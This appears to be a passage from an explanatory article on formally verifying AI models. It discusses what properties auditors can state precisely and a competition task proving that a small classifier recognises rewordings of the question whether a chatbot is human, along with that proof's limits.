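Even with more computing power, an auditor would still have to specify exactly what a proof should establish. For the lender's model that used only debt, the auditor could ask for a proof that changing an applicant's income never changes the score. That property is easy to state, but it compares two runs of the same model, and the competition's standard language couldn't express such comparisons until this year. There is no comparable formula for "gives safe medical advice" or "doesn't mislead the user". An accuracy guarantee like Gross and colleagues' also needs an answer key and a precise description of the inputs, and most uses of a language model have neither.

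For one set of questions in the competition, researchers tried to make a vague requirement precise. EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human when someone asks. The researchers collected ways of asking, generated rewordings of each, and used a language model to turn every sentence into a list of 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box that contained each group of rewordings. The verifier had to prove that a small classifier, with about 4,000 weights, recognises every point in the box as the same kind of question.

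A successful proof would still leave most of the requirement unchecked. A user might phrase the question in a way that falls outside every box, and a box might contain sentences that mean something else. The proof also starts from the 30 numbers, so it doesn't cover the language model that produced them. It covers only whether the classifier recognises the question, not whether the chatbot then answers truthfully.
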